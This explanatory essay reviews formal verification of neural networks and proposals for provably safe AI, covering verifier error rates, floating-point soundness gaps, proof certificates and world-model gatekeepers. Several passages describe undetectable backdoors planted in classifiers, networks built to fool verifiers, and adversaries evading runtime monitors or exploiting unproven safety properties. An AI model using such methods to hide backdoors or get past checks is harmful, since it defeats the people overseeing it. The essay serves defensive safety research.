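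Because verification is NP-complete, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every network, assuming P ≠ NP, as is commonly believed. A verifier could still be fast on most networks engineers care about, or always be fast but sometimes return "unknown". NP-completeness also doesn't set a maximum size for networks that can be verified, as the lattice networks show.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is stronger because it holds however much time is available. It states that no program can decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for all programs. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever prints "launch". Given any program A that never prints that word, we could write a new program that runs A and then prints "launch". Running the checker on the new program would tell us whether A ever finishes, but Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case.

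Rice's theorem does not apply to a ReLU network, because the network always finishes and has finitely many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Nor does it apply to a language model whose prompts and replies have a fixed maximum length, although checking every case is infeasible in practice. The theorem becomes relevant when a model writes programs or runs them without a limit on time and memory. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that no method can decide in general whether code is secure, so their oracle uses fixed rules. But the theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs, and engineers have produced many.

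The third result concerns deliberate sabotage. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that whoever trains a classifier can hide a backdoor in it, a secret way to get a chosen answer by slightly changing the input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can find the backdoor in a reasonable time by running the classifier. For certain simple kinds of network, even someone who can inspect all the weights cannot distinguish a network with a backdoor from one without.

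For the networks the theorem covers, a fast and sound robustness verifier must nearly always fail to certify even the honest ones. A sound verifier will never certify a sabotaged network as robust where the backdoor works, because the network isn't robust there. If the verifier were also fast and regularly certified honest networks of the same kind, its verdicts would distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out. The theorem does not show that every network has this problem. A buyer can refuse any network that comes without a proof, or insist on controlling the training.

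### Does incompleteness make safety unprovable?

A newer set of claims draws on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. The theorem shows that if a proof system is consistent, includes basic arithmetic and has proofs that a computer can check, there is some statement it can neither prove nor refute. Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argued from such results in 2025 that AI security and alignment have fundamental limits. Following him, Hasan (2026) claims in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that no fixed verifier, whatever its computing power, can certify all safe behaviour.

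Hasan writes one input to a system, its output and the policy it should follow as a single string of bits, x. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length of the shortest program that prints x. It is small for a million zeros and almost always large for a million coin tosses. Hasan's theorem states that for any sound system of proof, there is a limit beyond which it cannot prove any statement of the form

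P(x) and K(x) > n.

Suppose the proof system could prove, for some enormous n, that no program shorter than n bits can print a particular string x. A program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one of a statement of this form, and print the x in it. This program needs only a description of the proof system and the number n, so it is far shorter than n bits. But it prints x, which contradicts the proven statement.

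This argument never uses P(x), so the proof works just as well if we replace "the output complies with the policy" with "2 + 2 = 4". The statement is unprovable because of K(x) > n, and Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that such claims about complexity are unprovable beyond some limit.

Hasan then draws a corollary about P(x) alone, namely that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. This does not follow, because a verifier can certify that a case is safe without proving that it is complex. Suppose the policy says that a vehicle must stay below 30 miles per hour, and x includes a log of a million erratic speeds. K(x) may be huge, but a program can compare every speed with 30 in a fraction of a second, and the record of those comparisons is a proof of P(x). The corollary is false for any policy that a computer can check case by case.

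The corollary can be true when P(x) is undecidable, for example if the policy says that a program the system wrote must never crash on any input. Every sound verifier then misses infinitely many compliant cases, because if it missed only finitely many, someone could complete it by adding them to a list. Since only finitely many strings lie below any given complexity, some of the missed cases must lie above it. But this incompleteness comes from the policy's undecidability, as in Rice's theorem.

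Hasan recommends that systems attach to each output a proof of P(x) that a simple program can check. This is sensible, but it works only if such a proof exists, and according to the corollary, sometimes none does. Arguments from Gödel's theorem generally face a similar objection, because they show only that some true statements have no proof in a given system. It takes a further argument to show that the safety property an engineer needs is one of them.

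### Designing a system that can be verified

The standard reply to all these limits is that engineers can choose a system for which a proof is feasible, rather than having to verify arbitrary systems, much as programmers of safety-critical software avoid loops that might never end. Two-level lattice networks, for example, have a structure that permits fast, specialized verification algorithms. Engineers follow the same principle when they round the inputs of ACAS Xu or train classifiers to have tight bounds.

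*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) applied it to a model the size of GPT-2, on the task of choosing a single or double closing quotation mark to match the opening one. Somani first tried to find and verify the part of a trained model that does this. These attempts failed, and he concluded that "we must build the object we can verify."

He first trained a model with simpler functions in place of some standard ones, then removed the normalisation steps, which involve division and square roots. He then replaced the relevant attention head with a short program that follows explicit rules about which tokens to read, froze the rest of the model, and retrained only the connections to and from this program. The resulting circuit has three connections. A verifier took 67 seconds to prove, in exact arithmetic, that the circuit chooses the correct mark for all 1,280 prompts in a fixed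 list, and that small changes to the numbers just before the output do not alter the choice.

The changes to the model raised its average prediction error on ordinary text only slightly, from 3.13 to 3.21. But the proof covers only the rebuilt circuit and the listed prompts, and the verifier found a counterexample outside the list. The proof also compares only the two quotation marks, so a third token could be the model's most likely output. The circuit for a closely related task, matching square and curly brackets, was harder to isolate. It was exactly right only when it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads.

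Designing for verification suits components with a narrow job and few inputs. A general-purpose language model is useful because it accepts almost any prompt and can write long replies, and restricting it enough to make a proof feasible would make it much less useful. Its developer can still build small verifiable parts around it, such as a filter that blocks certain actions, but then has to show that those parts are enough to keep the whole system safe.

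## Checking that the verifier is right

A false "holds" verdict can go unnoticed until the system fails in use, because the verdict comes with no counterexample to run. The verdict may be false because of a mistake in the verifier's mathematics or code. It may also be true of the network the verifier analysed but false of the one in the product, because the two do their arithmetic differently.

### When the order of addition matters

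Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, which can have unlimited digits. Deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation. The usual 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216) it skips the odd numbers. Suppose a node has to add 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴. The exact answer is 1, but in 32-bit arithmetic

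(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, while (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1,

because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. If the property requires an output above 0.5, it holds for the exact network but fails on a computer that adds the numbers in the first order.

Engineers often do not know the order in which a network's numbers are added. Software libraries rearrange sums for speed, and graphics processors split them among parallel units, so the order can change from one run to the next. A typical ACAS Xu node adds about 50 numbers, and there are about 10⁷⁶ ways to add 50 numbers two at a time.

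Ordinary networks seldom mix numbers of such different sizes, but much smaller errors can also break a property. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, SoftSign is monotonic, meaning that a larger x always gives a larger result. In 32-bit arithmetic, an x of 15 gives 0.9375 but an x of 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994, so a proof that SoftSign is monotonic over the real numbers does not hold for the program.

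Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations. Those that use interval arithmetic round each lower limit down and each upper limit up, so the interval always contains the exact answer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that the interval may still not contain the deployed network's output. In the example above, a verifier that computes (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gets an interval containing only 1 and correctly proves that the exact output is above 0.5, but the deployed network may add in the other order and output 0.

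If the verifier did the operations in the product's order, it would bound 2²⁴ + 1 between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2. Subtracting 2²⁴ gives the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both results. Interval arithmetic can therefore cover the deployed network if the verifier can identify which orders produce the most extreme results. Szász and colleagues argue that covering every order the product might use takes far more computation than verifying the exact network.

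### Networks built to exploit the gap

A network's supplier can exploit these discrepancies. In work separate from their study of rounded inputs, Jia and Rinard exploited differences in numerical precision between the verifier and the product. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in the mixed-integer optimiser that a verifier relied on.

Szász and colleagues designed networks whose behavior depends on the environment in which they run, such as the precision or order of the additions. The network behaves well in exact arithmetic, so a verifier of the exact network can correctly report that the property holds, even though the network can misclassify most inputs in the targeted environment. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable, and they know of none that is sound when the order of operations varies unpredictably.

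These networks were built to fool the verifier, so the experiments do not show how often proofs about other networks fail in deployment. The experiments matter most to a buyer who does not fully trust the supplier. If that buyer wants a robustness proof to rule out a hidden backdoor, the proof must cover the arithmetic that the deployed network uses.

For an honest network, the engineer can often close the gap by proving the property with a margin. When a computer adds n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, in any order, the rounding error is at most about

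(n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ × (the sum of their absolute values).

For 50 numbers whose absolute values sum to 100, the rounding error is at most about 0.0003. The engineer can add up these limits through the layers and require the proven margin to exceed the total. For the sum of 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, the limit is about 4, so a proof that the output exceeds 0.5 gives no assurance about what the product will actually output.

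Szász and colleagues point to another option, which is to change the product to use fixed-point arithmetic. This keeps a set number of digits after the point and has a bounded rounding error that a verifier can account for. Exhaustive enumeration on the finished product also works, but only if the product adds in the same order every time.

Verifying the program that runs the network would be the most direct solution, but the tools are not ready. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The correct verdict for each was known in advance. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases and an incorrect one in 3%, so roughly one in five of their verdicts was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

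### Counting the mistakes

Verifiers built for neural networks do much better. In the main track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded no errors for five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT.

| Tool | Correct verdicts | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
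| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

The last column combines mistakes of very different importance because the published totals do not separate them. Many of Agate's errors were "fails" verdicts without valid evidence, because the tool was unfinished and had a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Such errors are easy to catch, unlike false "holds" verdicts.

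With the 150-point penalty, guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times out of 16. SobolBox, which can report "holds" based on samples, earned 190 points on the road-image benchmark and lost 300 for two mistakes. But a negative total on a benchmark counts as zero, so further errors there don't lower the score. NeuralSAT finished fourth overall despite its 94 errors, so a tool's rank is a poor guide to its soundness.

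The organisers also have to decide what counts as a mistake when rounding affects the answer. They used to accept counterexamples that missed the specification by no more than a small tolerance. Two contradictory verdicts could then both count as correct, because a property might hold in the stated range and fail just outside it. Since 2026, they have required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the range. They run the network on that input with a fixed version of the software. If the output clearly violates the property, the counterexample is valid and any tool that reported "holds" loses points. If the output violates the property only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still earns full points, but the tools that reported "holds" lose no points.

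This rule makes the competition reproducible but cannot settle the borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also uses rounded arithmetic and that another computer might give a different result.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

The organisers usually do not know the true answer to a problem. When tools disagree, a "fails" verdict is accepted only if it comes with a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, a false "holds" verdict scores 10 points, the same as a true one. The number of false proofs could therefore be higher than the error table shows.

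Agreement between several verifiers would be strong evidence if the tools made mistakes independently, but they have much in common. SuperSimple uses the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN. n2v is a successor to NNV, written by the same group. Several others use the optimiser Gurobi. Nearly all of them start from the same network file, so an error in translating the product into that file would affect every verdict based on it. Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately developed versions of a program and found that their mistakes were not independent either.

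Some benchmarks are also unlikely to reveal a faulty verifier. The vision-transformer benchmark excludes images for which an attack with 1,000 restarts could find a counterexample, so a broken tool that always answered "holds" would rarely be contradicted. Another image benchmark keeps some instances with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to expose unsound tools.

Problems with known answers make a better test. The competition's logic benchmark contains 50 networks for which the property holds and 50 for which it fails. SoundnessBench tests a harder case, using networks deliberately trained to contain counterexamples that standard attacks miss. If a verifier reports "holds" for a range that contains one of these counterexamples, the verdict is false, even if no other tool can show it.

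Such benchmarks are still tests, so they have the same statistical limits as other tests. Only 50 of the logic problems can produce a false "holds" verdict. By the 3/n rule, a perfect score on those 50 shows with 95% confidence that the verifier's rate of false "holds" verdicts is below 6% on similar problems, which is far too weak a bound to support a claim about a rare failure.

Each test can catch more errors if it checks the verifier's intermediate results as well as its final verdict. ACT runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that the values at the network's nodes fall within the computed bounds. If any value falls outside its bounds, there is an error, even if the final verdict is right.

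Researchers can also prove that the bounding rules are sound. For example, the upper line for an unstable ReLU is u(z − l)/(u − l). If a developer mistakenly writes u(z + l)/(u − l), then when l = −1 and u = 1, the line gives 0 at z = 1, where the ReLU outputs 1. Later calculations may then exclude outputs that the network can produce. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, present ProveSound, a program that finds such errors or proves that the rules are sound for networks of any layout. The developer must first write the rules in a special language. ProveSound does not check the much larger program that applies the rules, which can still contain bugs.

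### Certificates that carry their own evidence

Proof certificates avoid the need to trust the verifier's program. Suppose a verifier has concluded that no number x satisfies both x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2. The second condition is the same as −x ≤ −2. Adding it to the first gives

x − x ≤ 1 − 2, or 0 ≤ −1,

which is impossible. The certificate is the pair of multipliers (1, 1), which tells the checker to take each condition once and add them. For 2x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −1, the multipliers are (1, 2), and the sum is again 0 ≤ −1. The checker needs only to confirm that the multipliers are not negative, that the variables cancel and that the resulting statement is false. A theorem called the Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a finite set of linear inequalities has no solution.

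A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its certificate needs a separate set of multipliers for each linear case. For example, the earlier network outputs y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The verifier reports that y never exceeds 1.5. The checker can confirm this as follows.

1. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = x₁ − x₂. A counterexample would satisfy x₁ ≤ 1, −x₂ ≤ 0 and −x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1.5. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −0.5.
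2. If x₁ < x₂, then y = x₂ − x₁. A counterexample would satisfy x₂ ≤ 1, −x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ −1.5. Adding these also gives 0 ≤ −0.5.
3. Every pair of inputs falls into one of these cases, so no counterexample exists.

The verifier had to decide where to split and which multipliers to use, but the checker does no searching. If a bug makes the verifier omit a case or choose bad multipliers, the checker rejects the certificate, so the engineer is left without a proof rather than accepting a false one.

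*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) brought this approach to Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. Its checker was written in C++ and had no formal guarantee of its own (Komendantskaya, *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, 2025). Rounding is a particular danger because slightly inaccurate multipliers may appear to cancel when they do not, or produce a tiny negative number when the true result is zero.

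Desmartin and colleagues therefore built a new checker in Imandra, an industrial theorem prover. Imandra can calculate without rounding, and it can run programs and prove them correct in the same language, so the proof applies to the code that runs. Komendantskaya describes the result as the first certified proof checker for neural-network verification. People still have to trust Imandra and the definition of what the checker should accept, but no longer have to trust Marabou.

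The fastest verifiers could in principle produce a similar certificate. For α,β-CROWN, a checker could recompute each bound without rounding from the recorded values of α and β, and confirm that the branches cover the whole range. The certificate might be very large, since one proof can involve hundreds of thousands of branches. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs for "holds" verdicts as a longer-term goal of the competition, so even a winning tool may still give that verdict without a certificate.

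### Checkers written by AI

AI systems can now write verification tools faster than people can review them. For example, Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to create Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. Vibecheck had no recorded errors, but that record has the same limits as any other tool's.

In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) used certificates to make such code easier to trust. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, while a human stated what each component should do and reviewed the specifications. The checkers were for general-purpose logic solvers, programs that determine whether a set of conditions can all be true together. Many software verifiers, including ProveSound, depend on these solvers.

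For most certificate formats, the agents wrote two checkers with separate code and proofs, and different software verified each. They then checked every answer that the solver z3 had given while Verus, a program verifier, analysed 20 pieces of software, including the checkers themselves. All 3,726 answers passed. Checking them took 1,345 seconds, about as long as the 1,405 seconds Verus had needed for its analysis. For another solver, clingo, writing out proofs added about 16% to the running time. These timings come from one busy laptop and do not concern neural networks, but they suggest that using certificates need not be prohibitively slow.

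Philipp reports that the project also exposed soundness defects in five established solvers and three proof checkers. One of the checkers, drat-trim, could misread 10 as 8. In its input, each statement has a number, and a minus sign marks the statement as false. The conditions "8" and "−010" therefore mean that statement 8 is true and statement 10 is false. Because of the leading zero, drat-trim read "010" as a base-eight number, which equals 8. It then found a contradiction and accepted a proof that the conditions could not both hold. An unverified checker can thus accept a false certificate.

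A correct proof checker can also accept a valid proof about the wrong problem. In one of Philipp's tests, the solver Sundance was supposed to assume that x = 1, drop that assumption, assume that x = 2, and determine whether the remaining conditions had a solution. They did, since x could be 2. But Sundance ignored the instruction to drop the first assumption, so it reported that no solution existed and produced a valid proof that x cannot be both 1 and 2. The verified checker accepted the proof because it had received Sundance's version of the problem. To prevent this, a checker has to read the original problem itself and confirm that the proof uses only conditions found there.

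Neural-network verification has the same weak point. Until 2026, the competition's specification format had no precisely defined syntax, and each team wrote its own program to read it. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools differed subtly in what they accepted. The new version has a formal grammar and shared programs for reading it, which makes disagreements less likely, but an error in a shared program could affect every tool that uses it.

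Philipp's team of agents made mistakes that its own tests missed. One specification failed four of six independent reviews, although an automated program had reported full success each time. In another experiment, altered checkers printed "verified" after rejecting a proof. They still passed verification at first, because the correctness proof did not cover the lines that print the verdict. When Philipp planted defects, the verified checkers rejected all the false proofs, but six weaknesses appeared in the tools and rules that controlled the agents' work. He fixed these and repeated the same attacks, but this does not show that new attacks would fail.

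Almost all the agents used the same AI model, so their reviews may share blind spots, as Philipp concedes. People did not read most of the roughly 132,000 lines of proofs and checker code, but they had to review about 5,000 lines of specifications. A mistake in the specifications could make a correct proof useless.

### What to demand of a verification report

A report that names a verifier and states "property holds" leaves the reader unable to check most of this. A judge should ask for the following:

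1. **The exact files.** The report should identify the network and property files so that another person can confirm that they match the product. It should state how the product's own model became the file that the verifier read.
2. **The arithmetic covered.** If the proof concerns real numbers, the supplier should give a limit on the product's rounding error and show that the property holds by a larger margin. If the proof covers floating-point arithmetic, the report should specify the precision, software, processor and possible orders of addition. The developers of PyRAT, for example, claim floating-point soundness for ordinary processors.
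3. **Every verdict.** The report should include timeouts and "unknown" results as well as successes, with the verifier's version and settings. It should separate proofs from conclusions based on samples. Each counterexample should come with the output that the finished product gives for it.
4. **A certificate for each "holds".** A separate checker should accept it, using exact arithmetic and reading the original network and property files. The report should say whether anyone has proved that checker correct.
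5. **Evidence about the verifier where no certificate exists.** This should include its results on problems with known answers, especially hidden counterexamples in networks of the same type. A second verifier with a different method is also useful, but the report should list the code and files that the two share.
6. **A list of what remains trusted.** This includes the programs that read the files, the checker, the software that compiles it and the code that prints the verdict. Philipp attaches such a list to every component, so a reader can see which parts nobody has proved correct.

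For a small network such as those in ACAS Xu, a supplier may be able to provide all of this, or avoid much of it by rounding the inputs and running the finished product on every combination of them. For a large image classifier, the supplier may have only an uncertified verdict about the exact network, which the judge should treat as evidence from a program that can be wrong.

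## Extending a proof to the whole system and its surroundings

A certificate that passes every check may still cover only the numerical inputs and outputs of one component. A claim that the whole system is harmless needs further premises about everything between that component and the people who could be harmed.

### From a component to a claim about harm

Consider a machine that makes DNA to order, which a terrorist might use to obtain a virus that an AI has designed. Suppose an engineer has proved that the machine's screening program rejects every sequence missing from an approved list. To conclude that the machine cannot produce a dangerous virus, the engineer also has to show that:

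1. every order passes through the screening program, and no other software can start the machine;
2. the processor runs the program as written, and nobody has tampered with either;
3. the machine makes the sequence that the program approved;
4. no approved sequence is dangerous, whether alone or joined to others.

A verifier could help with the surrounding software. The claims about the processor and the chemistry also require measurements and inspections. No analysis of the machine can establish whether a sequence is dangerous, because that is a question of biology.

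The engineer could instead promise only that the machine makes nothing off the list. This is much easier to prove, but its value for safety depends on the people who write the list.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general three-part scheme for proving claims about a system's effects.

- The **world model** describes what would happen if the system produced a given output. It needs enough detail to express the harm in question, and it should record where it is uncertain or does not apply.
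- The **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable, in terms that the world model contains. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide the acceptable level of risk, ideally by collective deliberation.
- The **verifier** shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, and supplies a certificate or a bound that others can audit.

In a simple case, the guarantee might read

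for all w in W, the probability of harm in w is at most r,

where W contains every way in which the world model allows the surroundings to behave, and r is the highest acceptable probability. The proof carries over to the real world only if the real surroundings behave like some member of W. The verifier cannot check that.

A small program called a gatekeeper can check each action the AI proposes and allow it only if it comes with a valid proof that the action meets the specification. The scheme therefore does not require a proof about the AI's weights, and the AI can be of any size. However, the world model has to cover the consequences of any action the AI proposes.

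Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
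| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests of a stated property |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Formal logic in which neural networks define some terms | Automated attacks guided by the system's outputs |
| 5 | None needed, because the property holds in every possible world | Formal parts that AI wrote and people audited | Automated attacks that also use its internal states |
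| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same search, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked at any time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

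They think a strong guarantee requires a verifier of level 8 or higher. A high level in one column cannot make up for a low one in another. For example, a level-9 proof that uses a level-1 world model shows only that the system is safe inside a simulator nobody understands.

The top level for world models is easy to reach for some properties. For example, the statement that a network's output is never negative holds in every possible world, because it mentions nothing outside the network. The top level is harder to reach when the property concerns harm, because most harms involve something outside the network.

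The proposal's examples therefore vary widely in difficulty. One is an AI that translates C programs into Rust. The specification is that both versions behave alike, and the world model is little more than the permitted inputs and an attacker's abilities. Another is an AI that designs climate interventions and proves that they will stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems.

### The argument that only proof will hold

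In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the stronger claim that proof is the only dependable protection against an AI more capable than people. Such an adversary could manipulate the evidence people usually base their trust on, but it could not prove a false theorem. People can check a proof with a simple program, however clever the proof's author was. The checker for Metamath, an established proof language, takes about 300 lines of code.

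They argue that nothing weaker will do, as follows.

1. Gödel's completeness theorem, a different result from his incompleteness theorem, says that a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in everything the axioms could describe.
2. A computer has finitely many states, so if it has no way to violate a safety property, a proof of the property exists.
3. If no proof exists, there must therefore be a way to violate the property.
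4. A sufficiently capable AI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it.

The argument is valid up to the third step for a machine that the axioms describe completely. It hardly needs Gödel, since listing every state the machine can reach and checking that none is unsafe is already a proof.

The conclusion is harder to apply because engineers usually know only that nobody has found a proof, not that none exists. The shortest proof might be as long as the list of states. The adversary also has to find the violation, which may be too hard even for a very capable AI. Encryption depends on this difficulty. Anyone who guesses a 128-bit key can read the message, so a violation exists. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a machine that tried 10¹⁸ of them per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Nobody has proved that faster attacks are impossible. Tegmark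 and Omohundro's own design uses cryptographic signatures, so it also relies on violations that exist but are too hard to find.

The argument is strongest where an adversary can search the same inputs more effectively than the testers, as the attackers did with KataGo.

Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs of safety at every level of the world's infrastructure. Software would carry a proof that it meets its specification, an idea George Necula introduced in the 1990s as proof-carrying code. Processors would run only software that carries such a proof. A bioterrorist would then have to get past the AI that designs molecules, the data centre that runs it, the machine that makes the DNA and the drones that spread the virus, each of which would require a proof of safety before acting.

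They also expect most powerful systems in use to be ordinary code instead of neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Networks would discover the algorithms, and AI tools would then rewrite these as programs. Tegmark (2023) described a toy example in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. A network learned to add binary numbers, and an automatic tool converted the learned algorithm into Python. A formal proof then showed that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data.

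### Modelling physics, biology and people

The main objection to both proposals is that nobody can write an adequate world model. Some versions of this objection are stronger than others.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's point that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate within known limits, and that a specification can require the system to stay within them. Quantum gravity, for example, appears irrelevant to today's AI systems. This reply seems sufficient for most machines, since engineers still use Newton's laws to design bridges a century after relativity replaced them.

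*Biology is harder, because knowing the basic laws does not make their consequences computable.* In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) criticized the idea that DNA machines should prove their products safe for humans. He said that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, along with quantum chemistry, and that biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. In work published in 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated only 20 minutes in the life of one cell, using a bacterium with an artificially reduced genome to make the task manageable. A human body has tens of trillions of far more complex cells.

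Supporters answer that the model W does not have to predict exactly what will happen. It can allow many more possibilities than necessary, as long as they include what does happen. Verifiers use the same kind of over-approximation when they compute bounds wider than a network's true range of outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people this way, by listing what a person might do and requiring a proof that holds for everything on the list.

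The example of a car shows how strong a guarantee this approach can give and how much it can restrict the system. Suppose the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and a pedestrian is standing 2 metres to the side of its path. The model allows the pedestrian to move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, so they could enter the car's path in two thirds of a second. The car can stop in that time if it is travelling at no more than 5 × 2/3, or about 3.3 metres per second. If it keeps to that speed and brakes as soon as the pedestrian moves, it will stop before they meet, whichever of the allowed movements the pedestrian makes.

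But if the model also includes sprinters, who can run at 10 metres per second, the car can travel at no more than 1 metre per second, which is slower than walking. The engineer has to choose between leaving some real pedestrians out of the model and building a car that few people would want.

Over-approximation could also make the DNA problem more manageable. A program could check only whether a virus might enter a human cell, without predicting how ill it would make someone. It would compare each protein that the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence if any pair might let the virus in. This would block some useful gene therapies, which may be acceptable. However, the guarantee requires a method of predicting protein binding that never misses a real match, and biologists do not have one. The check could also pass a sequence that encodes a poison.

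*Over-approximation cannot prove a system safe when its main effect is on what people think.* A cautious model of a chatbot's reader would have to allow that the reader might do anything after seeing a reply, including something terrible, so no reply would count as safe. To prove anything useful, the model would have to rule out some reactions, and we cannot determine with certainty from psychology which ones. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and interpretable, and note that such a model would itself be a general AI.

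They also argue that adequate world models must be possible if AI is as dangerous as people fear, because an AI would have to predict the world reliably to carry out complicated plans to take control. But a safety proof needs more than this, since it has to cover all possible plans, while an attacker has to predict the outcome of only one. The attacker's predictions may also come from a network that nobody can read or audit.

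### Starting conditions and runtime checks

Even a perfect model needs data about the present state of the world, and nobody can measure a person in enough detail to start an exact simulation, let alone everyone a system might affect. In 2024, researchers at Google and Harvard published a detailed map of one cubic millimetre of human brain tissue, about a millionth of a whole brain. The data took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes).

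Over-approximation also helps here, because the model can start from a range of states instead of a single one, as Julian and Kochenderfer did when they followed whole cells of aircraft positions forward in time. This works if the range grows slowly, but in a chaotic system small differences grow exponentially. If the uncertainty about an object's position starts at 1 millimetre and doubles every second, it exceeds a kilometre after 20 seconds, and a proof covering that whole range may be impossible.

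Uncertainty about the model itself also accumulates. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. If a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps in the model, the probability that it is safe in reality is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this is 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000.

Both calculations favour short proofs that the system keeps renewing with new measurements. A runtime monitor compares the sensor readings with what the model allows. If they disagree, or if the next proof fails, a simpler backup controller takes over. In the car, the backup is the brake. A neural network can choose the route and speed, as long as a small verified program checks at every moment that braking would still prevent a collision. The safety proof then depends on the brake, the sensors and the rule for switching between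 controllers, not on the network's decisions.

The guarantee holds only if the real world is in W. The system therefore still needs a monitor to check for signs that the world is outside W, though some critics say a guarantee would make the monitor pointless.

This is the most convincing reply, because engineers can build and test such monitors without a complete model of the world. The monitors still need sensors that detect the problem in time and a safe state that the system can enter. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a chatbot cannot take back a message that someone has read. An adversary may also cause harm while keeping every measured quantity within its expected range.

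### Whether the problem has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds is not against formal verification in general, and he maintains a popular tool for testing software against stated properties. His talk raised three further objections to relying on formal verification for AI safety.

He called model weights "completely intractable to reason about", because even a small language model has billions of parameters. The results in neural-network verification support him. A gatekeeper avoids this difficulty by checking the AI's proposed actions instead of analysing its weights. Rewriting the network as ordinary code would avoid it too, but so far the evidence for this comes from small tasks such as binary addition and matching quotation marks.

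His next objection to the gatekeeper is that a proof relative to a world model still requires someone to show that the model matches reality, so he thinks it only moves the problem. He would prefer researchers to list the dangers directly and explain why each would or would not occur. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory has since reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

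The bridge example supports mathematical models in general more than it supports guarantees. Engineers add safety margins because they know their models are approximate, and a bridge does not look for mistakes in its designer's calculations. Stating the assumptions is still useful, because an expert can dispute a written limit on how fast pedestrians move but not an assumption hidden in a network's training data. This benefit disappears if the world model is a large network or is too long for experts to audit. Hatfield-Dodds's objection therefore holds for a model of society, but not for a model of a car's brakes.

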